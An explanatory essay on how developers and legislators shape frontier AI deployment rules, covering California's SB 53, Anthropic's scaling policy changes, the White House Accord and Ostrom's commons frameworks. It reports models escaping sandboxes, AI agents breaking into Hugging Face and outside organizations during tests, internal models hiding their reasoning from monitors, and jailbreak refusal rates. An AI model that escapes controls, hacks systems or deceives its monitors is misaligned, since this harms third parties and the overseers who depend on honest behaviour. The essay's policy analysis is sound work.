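# How developers and regulators jointly make the rules for deploying frontier AI

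## What is being governed, and by whom

A small number of companies build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number at five to ten in the United States. No one is in overall charge of the rules on when and how anyone may use these systems. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI write policies for themselves, state legislatures pass laws, the White House issues orders and collects promises from executives, and the European Union has its own act and code. Outside testers, working with the companies' permission, supply part of the evidence. Congress had passed no frontier safety statute by December 2026.

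Joint rule-making is any arrangement in which developers and public authorities both shape the content of a rule that is binding or expected to be followed. Most rules now in force for frontier AI fit this definition to some degree.

### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. That definition is too vague for a court, so legislators use the amount of computation that goes into training as a proxy. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, known as SB 53, sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations in total, including those a developer uses for later fine-tuning, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the House of Representatives, has the same threshold, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

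The proxy is useful because a developer can usually work out before training whether the law will apply, but it will probably work less well over time. Ball and Ramakrishnan note the common criticism that as computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold ends up covering models well behind the frontier. They add that much of a system's power now comes from the software around the model and the computing that runs it, neither of which a training threshold measures. To address this, California requires a yearly review of the definition, with the first due by January 1, 2027. The state's Department of Technology can only recommend changes, which the legislature would then have to enact.

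A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what safeguards it applies at each level of risk. SB 53 requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow one. The required framework covers "catastrophic risk", roughly the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. The developer, not the state, sets the thresholds for its safeguards.

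Outside evaluators are people or organizations that test a developer's models or check its safety practices but are not employed by it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) names three that tested Anthropic's newest model before its release in November 2026: the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), the research nonprofit METR, and Frontier Design. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose the extent to which such evaluators took part, but a developer that used none can comply with this rule by saying so.

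### Three forms of deployment

Deployment means putting a model to use, and it includes internal use, where only the developer's own staff can reach the model. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes a case from August. An employee set an unreleased research version of Claude, the company's line of models, to work on the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that has been open since 1859. The model did not solve it but raised the best known bound in a related problem from 41.6% to 67.2%. In November an Anthropic mathematician announced a full proof that he had developed with Claude. Eisenstadt and Metz reported in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that the claim still lacked independent verification, although one MIT scientist said he had checked it on his own computer.

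The other two forms are limited access, where the developer opens a model to selected customers, and general release, where anyone may use it. Anthropic did both with a single model on November 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products share the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 is available to all users, with filters that block high-risk requests in cybersecurity and most biology research tasks. When a filter blocks a request, a different Claude model answers instead. Mythos 5.2 is available to organizations approved through one of two verification programs, though Help Net Security reports that enterprise customers outside the cybersecurity program can still use Mythos through a code-scanning product.

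A release decision covers the model, its filters and the list of people who may use it. A rule that applied only to the model would treat Fable and Mythos the same.

Deployment in the broader sense includes a developer's internal use of a model, but under California's SB 53, to "deploy" a model is to make it available to a third party. A developer therefore must publish a transparency report only when outsiders get access. A large developer's framework must still cover internal use, and the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. Those summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

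The narrow definition matters more as the gap widens between the models companies use internally and the ones they sell. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen unnamed sources, who describe unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones and a debate inside both companies over whether to keep future models internal permanently. Anonymous sources are weak evidence of how powerful those models are, but nobody disputes that internal use can do harm. Mills also attributes to unreleased models the Hugging Face hack of July 2026, in which AI agents under test broke into a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's spokesperson told her that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

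### Who has the information and who has the authority

The developer has the training records and the transcripts, and it can build tests that an outsider could not. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic wrote more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), and the model could solve most of them only by getting out. Help Net Security reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. Anyone writing a sensible rule about escapes needs figures like these, and the company produces them.

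A developer can also change its practice in days, without a legislative vote. In late September 2026 OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it was not good enough at staying within its authorization. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) adds that the company briefly paused training of its most capable systems, resumed after cutting off their internet access, and released a replacement nearly two months after scrapping GPT-6.1. SB 53, by comparison, took almost nine months to get from introduction to enactment. OpenAI released three families of models in less time than that, from April to early September 2026 (OpenAI, *The demand for frontier intelligence*). A Utah legislator quoted in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) said "Three years is a lifetime in AI" when objecting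 to a federal proposal that would hold off state rules for that long.

A developer cannot control its rivals. OpenAI can stop its own training but not Anthropic's, and a company that withholds a model while a competitor sells one risks losing customers. This is one reason companies ask for limits on themselves, provided the limits apply to everyone. Mills reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development.

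The developer is also poorly placed to weigh harm that falls on other people. Many of the people a catastrophic incident would hurt are neither customers nor shareholders, and they have no say in whether a model is released. Employees with direct knowledge of the unreleased models told Mills they fear that executives will put profit ahead of safety. A government can bind every firm in its territory, and it is loosely accountable to the people who have no say in the developer's decision. That accountability has some basis in practice. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) mentions an exit poll from the midterm elections in which more than half of voters said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice.

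Information and authority are not cleanly split between developers and governments. Developers do not fully understand their own systems. Both 5.2 models voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did, and Anthropic concedes that this makes their behavior in ordinary use harder to predict. Governments have some information of their own, since the UK institute runs its own tests, but the institute relies on developers for access to unreleased models.

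In passing SB 53, California's legislature found that major developers had already adopted voluntary frameworks, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. Ball and Ramakrishnan go further and say that the main task of a frontier AI regime for now is arguably to inform policymakers and the public. That seems right, because a government that wrote detailed technical rules today without the developers' evidence would mostly be guessing. Developers left to themselves would write better-informed rules, but each set would bind only the company that wrote it, and that company could drop it at any time.

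### The forms a rule can take

Five forms were in use as of December 2026.

- A company policy is a rule that a developer writes for itself and can rewrite. Anthropic's requirement that organizations pass a verification program before they get direct access to Mythos 5.2 is one.
- A signed pledge is a public promise by several companies that no court will enforce as law. The example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026; Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* describes the executives as promising to "self-police" AI development.
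- A negotiated code is a detailed text that developers, officials and independent experts work out together and that companies may then choose to sign. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives its signatories a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.
- A statute is a law that a legislature passes and that binds whoever it covers, willing or not. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, as Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, notes in a survey of the American rules.
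- An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, which needs no vote in Congress. The order of June 2, 2026 told agencies to design, by August 1, a voluntary framework through which developers engage with the government before releasing a model, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026).

The order binds the agencies, but developers can choose whether to take part, so a rule's label is a poor guide to its force. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* describes an arrangement in which a developer gives the government early access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Tech Policy Press reported that the order also rules out turning this arrangement into mandatory licensing or preclearance.

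SB 53 requires a developer to write a framework covering topics the state lists, and makes that framework legally binding on the developer. If the developer makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. An analysis from the think tank Brookings describes the act as an attempt to turn years of voluntary corporate commitments into something the public can monitor and enforce.

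The act's incident-reporting section can also make advisory federal guidance binding on developers that choose to follow it. California may designate a federal guidance document as equivalent to its own reporting rules. A developer that then opts to follow the guidance satisfies the state's requirements, but if it falls short of the guidance, it violates California law.

### Feedback

Rule-makers need feedback, which is information about whether a rule is working, received in time to change it. Feedback has four stages: an event happens, someone detects it, the rule-maker hears of it, and someone traces it to a cause that the rule could affect. If any stage fails, the rule-maker learns nothing useful.

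Within a single company, there can be few steps between an incident and a change in the rules. After OpenAI learned that test versions of its models had reached third-party platforms online, the people at the company who set the conditions for training cut off internet access, a cause they could address.

More can go wrong when the rule-maker is public, as the reporting provisions in AGORA's text of SB 53 show. First, an event has to meet the definition of a reportable incident. Loss of control over a model is a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury, so an escape that injures nobody does not qualify under that heading. Second, someone has to notice the incident. Another kind of reportable incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The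 developer is best placed to detect this deception but is also its target. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or supply a cover story for it.

The developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Neither deadline applies to an incident that nobody discovers. The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether internal use was involved, but it need not give a cause. Starting in January 2027, the office will send the legislature an anonymized, aggregated annual summary, from which it may be hard to tell which safeguard failed. Few reports in a year could mean that the rule is working, but could equally mean that incidents are not being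 discovered or reported.

Some members of Congress have noticed the gap at the fourth stage. Lau and colleagues report that a new cross-party House caucus on AI safety plans to respond rapidly to AI incidents and assess their causes. But a caucus is an informal group of members and cannot compel anyone to hand over evidence.

### The decisions in order

A designer of shared rules faces a series of choices, and the early ones narrow the later ones. The designer must first decide whether the problem suits shared governance at all. Much of the evidence on this comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how fishers, farmers and others manage resources they hold in common. If the problem is suitable, the designer must decide who writes the rules and which developers they cover. The next choice is whether any developer that meets a standing rule may release a model, or a government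 reviews each model before release.

Approval is worth little unless someone checks the developer's claims, so the designer must decide who chooses the outside evaluators, who pays them and how much they get to see. The designer must also set penalties for broken commitments and divide authority among the American states, the US federal government and the European Union. The last decision is who reports incidents, to whom, and how soon the rules can change in response. For some risks, no reporting system will provide usable feedback in time, so the designer has to use something other than shared rules.

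## How company practices became rules, 2023 to 2026

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, voluntarily promised the Biden White House that they would have outsiders test their models before release, protect model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from theft, and report publicly on their systems' capabilities and limits. The promises did not specify when a model is too dangerous to release.

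Two months later, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from any developer. California now requires such frameworks by law, and New York and Illinois will require them from January 2027.

### The first framework

In its announcement, Anthropic credited ARC Evals, an outside testing group now called METR, with originating the approach. It also said it hoped the document would be useful to policymakers and other companies.

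Anthropic (2023) sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", loosely modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A model reached the third level if access to it would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it passed at least half of a set of tasks testing whether it could survive and gather resources on its own. Each task would take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. Anthropic would test for the next level after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) and every three months. It designed the tests to trigger before a model became dangerous.

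If a model reached the warning threshold before the safeguards for the next level were ready, Anthropic promised to pause training, and it promised to plan its finances so that it could afford to. The one stated exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly scaling up AI toward catastrophe. According to a footnote, the fact that other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to do so.

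Under the policy, Anthropic would publish its thresholds and, where possible, its test results, and would hold a model back if the safeguards were not good enough. Over the next three years, several states passed laws requiring disclosure, while the commitment to hold models back disappeared from both the bills and Anthropic's own policy.

Both were still in place in May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments hosted an AI summit in Seoul. OpenAI had published its own framework the previous December, and Google DeepMind had published one days before the summit. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, sixteen companies from several continents promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in France in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they set themselves. No one could penalize a company that missed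 the deadline or ignored its own framework. The practice did spread, perhaps because of this promise. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organization GovAI, counts eleven companies that adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic.

### SB 1047 and the veto

California's legislature was already trying to turn the same idea into law. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. The bill also prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling mass casualties or comparable harm. This prohibition would have made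 Anthropic's restraint a legal requirement, but a court, rather than the developer, would have made the final decision on whether the risk was acceptable.

OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill, as did many investors and several of California's members of Congress. Some argued that the federal government should set safety rules for frontier models. Others feared that developers would stop publishing model weights if they could be liable for what other people did with them. Anthropic, which had a policy much like the one the bill would require, asked in July for substantial changes. It wanted the state to judge companies mainly by whether their precautions had failed, and to have less power to intervene beforehand.

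Wiener accepted part of this in August. The amended bill dropped the proposed state agency for frontier models and required developers to take reasonable care instead of giving "reasonable assurance" of safety. It also narrowed the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm occurred. Anthropic then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, while OpenAI remained opposed.

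Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he objected to a test based on a model's cost and size, arguing that a smaller, specialized model might be just as dangerous and that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system would be used in a high-risk setting. These are fair criticisms of the threshold, but SB 53, which he signed a year later, also set its threshold at 10^26 operations. The two texts differ more in what they require of developers above that threshold.

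Newsom asked a group of academics to propose an alternative. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had publicly opposed SB 1047, led the group with Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which they published in June 2025, recommended that developers disclose their safety practices, that the state collect reports of incidents, and that the law protect whistleblowers. It also argued for independent assessment of developers' claims and warned against relying on training compute alone to decide which developers a law should cover.

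### What survived in SB 53

Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a narrower bill, mostly about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July he added disclosure requirements that drew on the experts' work. These revived the framework as a document developers had to publish, and developers would again decide what level of risk was acceptable.

The topics that an SB 53 framework must cover are similar to those in Anthropic's policy. A large developer must describe how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it secures unreleased model weights, and who inside the company makes sure that staff follow the rules. It must also explain how it reviews the safeguards before deciding to deploy a model, though the law does not forbid deployment if the review finds the safeguards inadequate.

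In September 2025, legislators also removed a provision from an earlier draft of SB 53 that would have required annual independent audits from 2030. On outside evaluation, SB 53 now requires developers only to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

Industry was more divided this time. Technology trade associations objected to adding another set of state rules. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant with California's requirements if they had signed the EU's code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final text met a small part of this request by letting the state accept federal guidance in place of its own incident-reporting rules. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025.

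Besides deadlines for reporting incidents, SB 53 added penalties and duties that the company policies lacked. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, or retaliate against specified employees who raise concerns about catastrophic danger. These duties also bind companies that had not voluntarily published a framework.

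### New York and Illinois

New York went through a similar process in about half the time. Assemblymember Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025. That version prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies and their investors lobbied against it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December, but only after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of California's law.

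The rewrite removed the ban on unsafe deployment and cut the penalties by 90%. According to The Paypers, a trade news site, fines can now reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later violations. The act covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the same cutoff as in California's law. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

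New York also created a state office, DIGIT, to oversee the large developers, which must register with it by January 1, 2027. DIGIT will review their frameworks with a research center at Binghamton University that has $55 million in donations and capital. The center will also evaluate advanced AI systems itself. The effect of the reviews depends on what the reviewers can do about a framework they find inadequate. The act requires developers to have a framework and follow it, but this does not by itself give reviewers the power to reject one.

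Illinois's SB 315 includes the audit requirement that California had dropped. The law takes effect at the start of 2027 with requirements similar to California's, and Tam notes that annual independent compliance audits begin in 2028. These audits check whether a company has done what it said it would do, so a developer could pass by following a weak framework.

### Anthropic drops the pledge to pause

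By the time SB 53 took effect in January 2026, Anthropic had already loosened its policy several times. In October 2024 it admitted that it had completed one round of tests three days late, and it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, explaining that this would avoid rushed work. In May 2025, the month it first activated its third-level safeguards, it narrowed the security standard so that it no longer had to protect model weights against sophisticated insiders. There were technical arguments for both changes, but in each case Anthropic itself decided how much to relax the standard it had to meet.

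In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. But the commitment had become more conditional. Williams and Freund point to a footnote, broadened in the second version, under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed the same thresholds without equivalent protections. The 2023 policy had allowed this only in an extreme emergency.

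The rewrite of February 24, 2026 removed the pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic commits to keeping its existing protections against help with chemical and biological weapons. Its recommendations for the industry are that developers make a strong argument for safety as models become more dangerous, and that their security be good enough to resist well-resourced attackers. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

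Anthropic will still delay a model in two situations. In the first, it has built or is about to build a highly capable model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It will then hold back until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has strong safety measures, and it will delay until its own are at least as good. Neither situation covers a close race in which one rival is careless, which is when a promise to pause would put the company at the greatest disadvantage and would probably be most needed.

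Anthropic mainly argues that its original pledge could make the world less safe, because if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic (2026) adds that it was much harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests do not show that the risk is high either. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but ambiguous results do not persuade them.

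Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He had pushed for the change for about a year, partly because he thought some old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. He also accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving people the impression that it would pause unilaterally. Many people had relied on that impression. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think Anthropic broke its commitments. Some of them conclude that no developer's safety promises are worth anything.

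Williams and Freund were hostile to the rewrite at first but became more favorable. They note that a company has a reason not to declare a threshold crossed if doing so would force it to pause, and they prefer an honest account of the constraints to a promise the company would not keep. They also doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. These points are plausible, but the pledge had some value even if a pause was unlikely, because Anthropic had chosen to make a commitment that would be embarrassing to break in public. Williams and Freund concede that publishing a report that admits to high risk and then releasing the model anyway will not draw the same reaction.

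Anthropic replaced the pledge with disclosure. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant additional risk, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the dangers. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress. A Risk Report must have outside review only if it covers a highly capable model and its public version omits information that matters to the overall assessment.

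Later amendments strengthened the policy slightly. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from management that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. The company also clarified that it can pause whenever it sees fit, which it could already do. Version 3.4 of the policy, effective July 8, 2026, still has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors.

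### The summer of 2026 and the White House Accord

Earlier policies and laws had mostly addressed harms that had not yet happened. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organizations in misconfigured evaluations. Both companies learned only afterward that their models had attacked real systems, which made it harder to argue that a developer could judge alone whether its controls worked.

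Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded on September 12 with an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He first proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the developer with nearly the same access as its own staff. He also proposed that the industry, and then governments, coordinate on the speed of development. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged to match it at OpenAI. The other steps needed the agreement of competitors or governments.

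On September 29, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits each company to four layers of control. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces much of the wording.

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The areas named are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the company must also ensure that its models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
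2. An internal team checks that these controls are working and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports from inside and outside the company and ensures that it deals with what they reveal.

The clause on hacking seems to respond to that summer's incidents. The rest more closely resembles how banks and listed companies manage risk, as the National Law Review observes. Borrowing this structure makes sense because a rule that requires working controls and someone to test them will probably stay useful longer than one that specifies how to build a model. Board oversight also lets a safety team take a warning to the board when management would rather ignore it.

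The Accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". It sets no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance. It does not define independence, so a company can select and pay its own auditor. Nobody has to publish the audit results, and there is no procedure for a board committee to follow if the auditor finds a serious problem shortly before a release. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common testing method either, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

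The Accord also falls short of the embedded evaluators that Amodei and Altman had offered two weeks earlier. An external auditor might visit once a year and read the documents the company chooses to provide, whereas an embedded evaluator would be present during the work. Embedded evaluation therefore depends on two companies keeping their promises. The Accord's advantage is that it includes more companies, among them Meta and xAI, and all six signatories accept outside assessment in principle.

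Companies that signed the Accord committed to more internal controls but less outside testing of their models than those that made the White House promises of 2023, which included external testing before release. Under the Accord, an auditor assesses whether a company's controls operate as intended, and a company could meet that requirement without letting the auditor test the model directly. The signatories did accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. The safety framework began to move into law this way, but it lost its restraint on companies in the process.

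### Does the law copy companies or hold them in place?

One reading of this history is that legislators only write down what the leading developers already do. The best evidence is Anthropic's statement, when it endorsed SB 53, that the bill's requirements "would formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. The required contents of a framework also support this reading. Even Illinois' audit has a precedent in Anthropic's 2026 policy, which commits the company to an outside review of its procedural compliance about once a year.

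Legislators twice tried to go further, in SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act, by prohibiting releases that posed an unreasonable risk. Neither prohibition became law, and the rules that passed were largely ones the leading companies could accept. Still, those rules did more than copy company practices. They turned one company's voluntary practice into an obligation for competitors that had never adopted it, and they added state fines and reporting deadlines, which no company policy had included.

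The other reading is that law stops companies from retreating. Anthropic said of SB 53 that "all covered models will be legally held to this standard". A large developer must now publish a framework, and it faces penalties if it ignores the one it has. The February rewrite partly supports this reading. Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause but expanded its disclosure, and Williams and Freund note that the new Risk Reports look broadly consistent with what California and the EU's code already expect companies to provide. It is hard to know how much the law contributed to this, because disclosure burdens a company much less than a pause and Anthropic had favored it long before any state required it.

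The same episode is the best evidence against the second reading. Anthropic dropped its most demanding promise less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The law did not prevent this, since it lets a developer weaken its framework if the developer does so openly. Anthropic had also moved its legal obligations into a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, while the Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. The attorney general probably cannot enforce a promise that appears only in the voluntary document. Companies therefore have an incentive to put their minimum commitments in the legal document and their more ambitious ones elsewhere, although there is no evidence that this was Anthropic's motive.

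So the law has held developers to disclosure but not to restraint, which it never required. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, a developer that abandoned its own pledge would still have had a legal duty not to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk. That duty would have been hard to enforce, because an attorney general trying to prove that a model was too dangerous would have started with the same biology tests Anthropic had used without being able to tell whether its own models had crossed the threshold.

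## Ostrom's frameworks for rules made by those they bind

Anthropic defended dropping its pledge to pause partly by arguing that restraint by one developer achieves little if its competitors carry on. People who share a fishing ground or a pasture face a similar problem. Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied how they deal with it, and was especially interested in groups that write the rules they must follow.

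### Hardin's pasture and what users did

A resource is common-pool if it is hard to exclude people from using it and each person's use leaves less for others. Fisheries, forests and groundwater basins are examples. It is also hard to exclude people from a public good such as a weather forecast, but one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else.

In 1968 the biologist Garrett Hardin argued that herders sharing an open pasture would ruin it. A herder who adds an animal gets all the profit, while everyone shares the damage from the extra grazing. So each herder keeps adding animals, even when all of them can see the grass disappearing. Many scholars and officials concluded that only government control or private ownership could save such resources.

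Ostrom and the economists Roy Gardner and James Walker reproduced this trap in a laboratory. Eight participants each received tokens, which they could put into a private account paying 5 cents a token or into a common pool. If the group put X tokens into the pool, it paid 23X − 0.25X² cents in total, divided among the participants in proportion to their contributions.

A token in the pool earns less as the total rises, from 14 cents when the group has put in 36 tokens to 7 cents at 64. The group does best at 36, where it earns 324 cents more than if the same tokens were in private accounts. At that point, however, a typical participant who moves one more token into the pool earns about 12.6 cents from it instead of 5, while the other seven lose about 7.9 cents in total. Each participant therefore earns more by adding tokens until the total reaches 64, where the group's gain has fallen to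 128 cents.

Participants who could not communicate put in even more than that. When the experimenters let them talk, they used the pool less and earned more, although nothing bound them to keep their word. Standard game theory predicts that such talk makes no difference.

Ostrom's colleagues also screened more than 500 case studies from outside the laboratory and found usable data on 44 groups of inshore fishers and 47 irrigation systems. Of the fishing groups, 33 had informal rules about who could fish in a particular place and how, and the other 11 had no organization. More than 70% of the irrigation systems run by farmers performed well, compared with about 40% of those run by governments. This comparison is weak evidence that farmers are better managers, because it covers only 37 systems and governments may have taken on the harder sites. But the cases do show that the outcome Hardin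 predicted can be avoided. Ostrom accepted that his prediction holds where users are strangers who cannot communicate effectively and so never develop agreements or sanctions.

### The Institutional Analysis and Development framework

Ostrom and her colleagues developed the Institutional Analysis and Development (IAD) framework to provide a common vocabulary for comparing, for example, a fishery in one country with an irrigation system in another. Its central concept is the "action situation", any setting in which people in different roles make choices that jointly produce an outcome. Examples include a meeting of water users and the release of an AI model.

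Three things shape what happens in an action situation: physical conditions, the characteristics of the community (such as its history and how much its members trust one another), and the rules-in-use. The rules-in-use are the rules people actually follow, which may differ from the written ones. Participants judge the results and may change the rules in response.

The framework divides an action situation into the same seven parts that a theorist would have to specify to analyze a game, with a type of rule for each part. In a village fishery, they might look like this:

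- Position rules create the roles, such as fisher and warden.
- Boundary rules determine who can take up a role and how they leave it. A village might admit only residents as fishers.
- Choice rules set out what someone in a role must, may or must not do, such as where a fisher may set nets.
- Aggregation rules determine how individual decisions combine into a joint one. Closing the season might take a majority vote.
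- Information rules cover who must, may or must not tell whom about what, such as a duty to report the day's catch.
- Payoff rules attach rewards and costs to actions and outcomes, such as a fine for fishing out of season.
- Scope rules limit which outcomes the participants can affect. The village might control catches in its own bay but not in the open sea.

Each type takes many forms in practice. The case studies contained 27 different boundary rules and 112 different choice rules.

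People make rules at three levels. Operational rules govern daily conduct, such as where to fish. Collective-choice rules determine who can change the operational rules and how. Constitutional rules determine who can make collective-choice rules. A fisher who thinks the closed season is too long can put up with it, ask the village meeting to shorten it, or campaign to change who can vote at the meeting.

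### One release, seven types of rule

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) had announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. With suitable tools, Astra could find new vulnerabilities and turn them into working attacks on a wide range of hardened targets without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards.

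The table fills in the seven types of rule for this release. Where it refers to California, the rules come from SB 53.

| Type of rule | The rule for Astra | Who set it |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Roles include ordinary user, advanced cybersecurity tester, and the state office that receives incident reports | OpenAI created the user and tester roles; California gave the office its role |
| Boundary | Selected organizations get the model first and a smaller group gets its strongest cyber functions; size thresholds determine which developers the law covers | OpenAI for access; California for the thresholds |
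| Choice | Ordinary users may not get help with advanced cyberattacks; OpenAI must follow its own published framework | OpenAI for users; California for OpenAI |
| Aggregation | OpenAI's judgment that its safeguards are good enough is sufficient for release | OpenAI; American law gives no outsider a veto |
| Information | OpenAI publishes a report at release and must tell the state about serious incidents | California sets the minimum; OpenAI decides what to add |
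| Payoff | OpenAI keeps the revenue and risks a fine of up to $1 million for a violation | OpenAI sets its prices; California sets the fine |
| Scope | The review covers severe harms that OpenAI's framework lists and catastrophic risks that the law defines | OpenAI and California |

OpenAI opened access to GPT-6 Astra in stages, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Organizations in a program called Daybreak Access got the model first, and paying ChatGPT customers and outside software developers were to follow within days. A small group of testers got the advanced cybersecurity functions, which OpenAI planned to extend to more people doing defensive work.

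Developers also control who can enter as an outside evaluator. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the UK AI Security Institute would not get to test new models from either company. Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. It gave the institute access again to test the model it released in November.

Software enforces many of the choice rules. OpenAI built classifiers (programs that sort activity into allowed and suspect) that check Astra's reasoning and actions and can halt a task automatically. A ChatGPT user may then have to review the action before continuing, while a task running through the API, which connects other companies' software to the model, stops. The model is also supposed to refuse forbidden requests. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get around its restrictions on cyber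 assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. The written rule forbids all such help, so the rule-in-use is still slightly looser, at least before the other safeguards apply.

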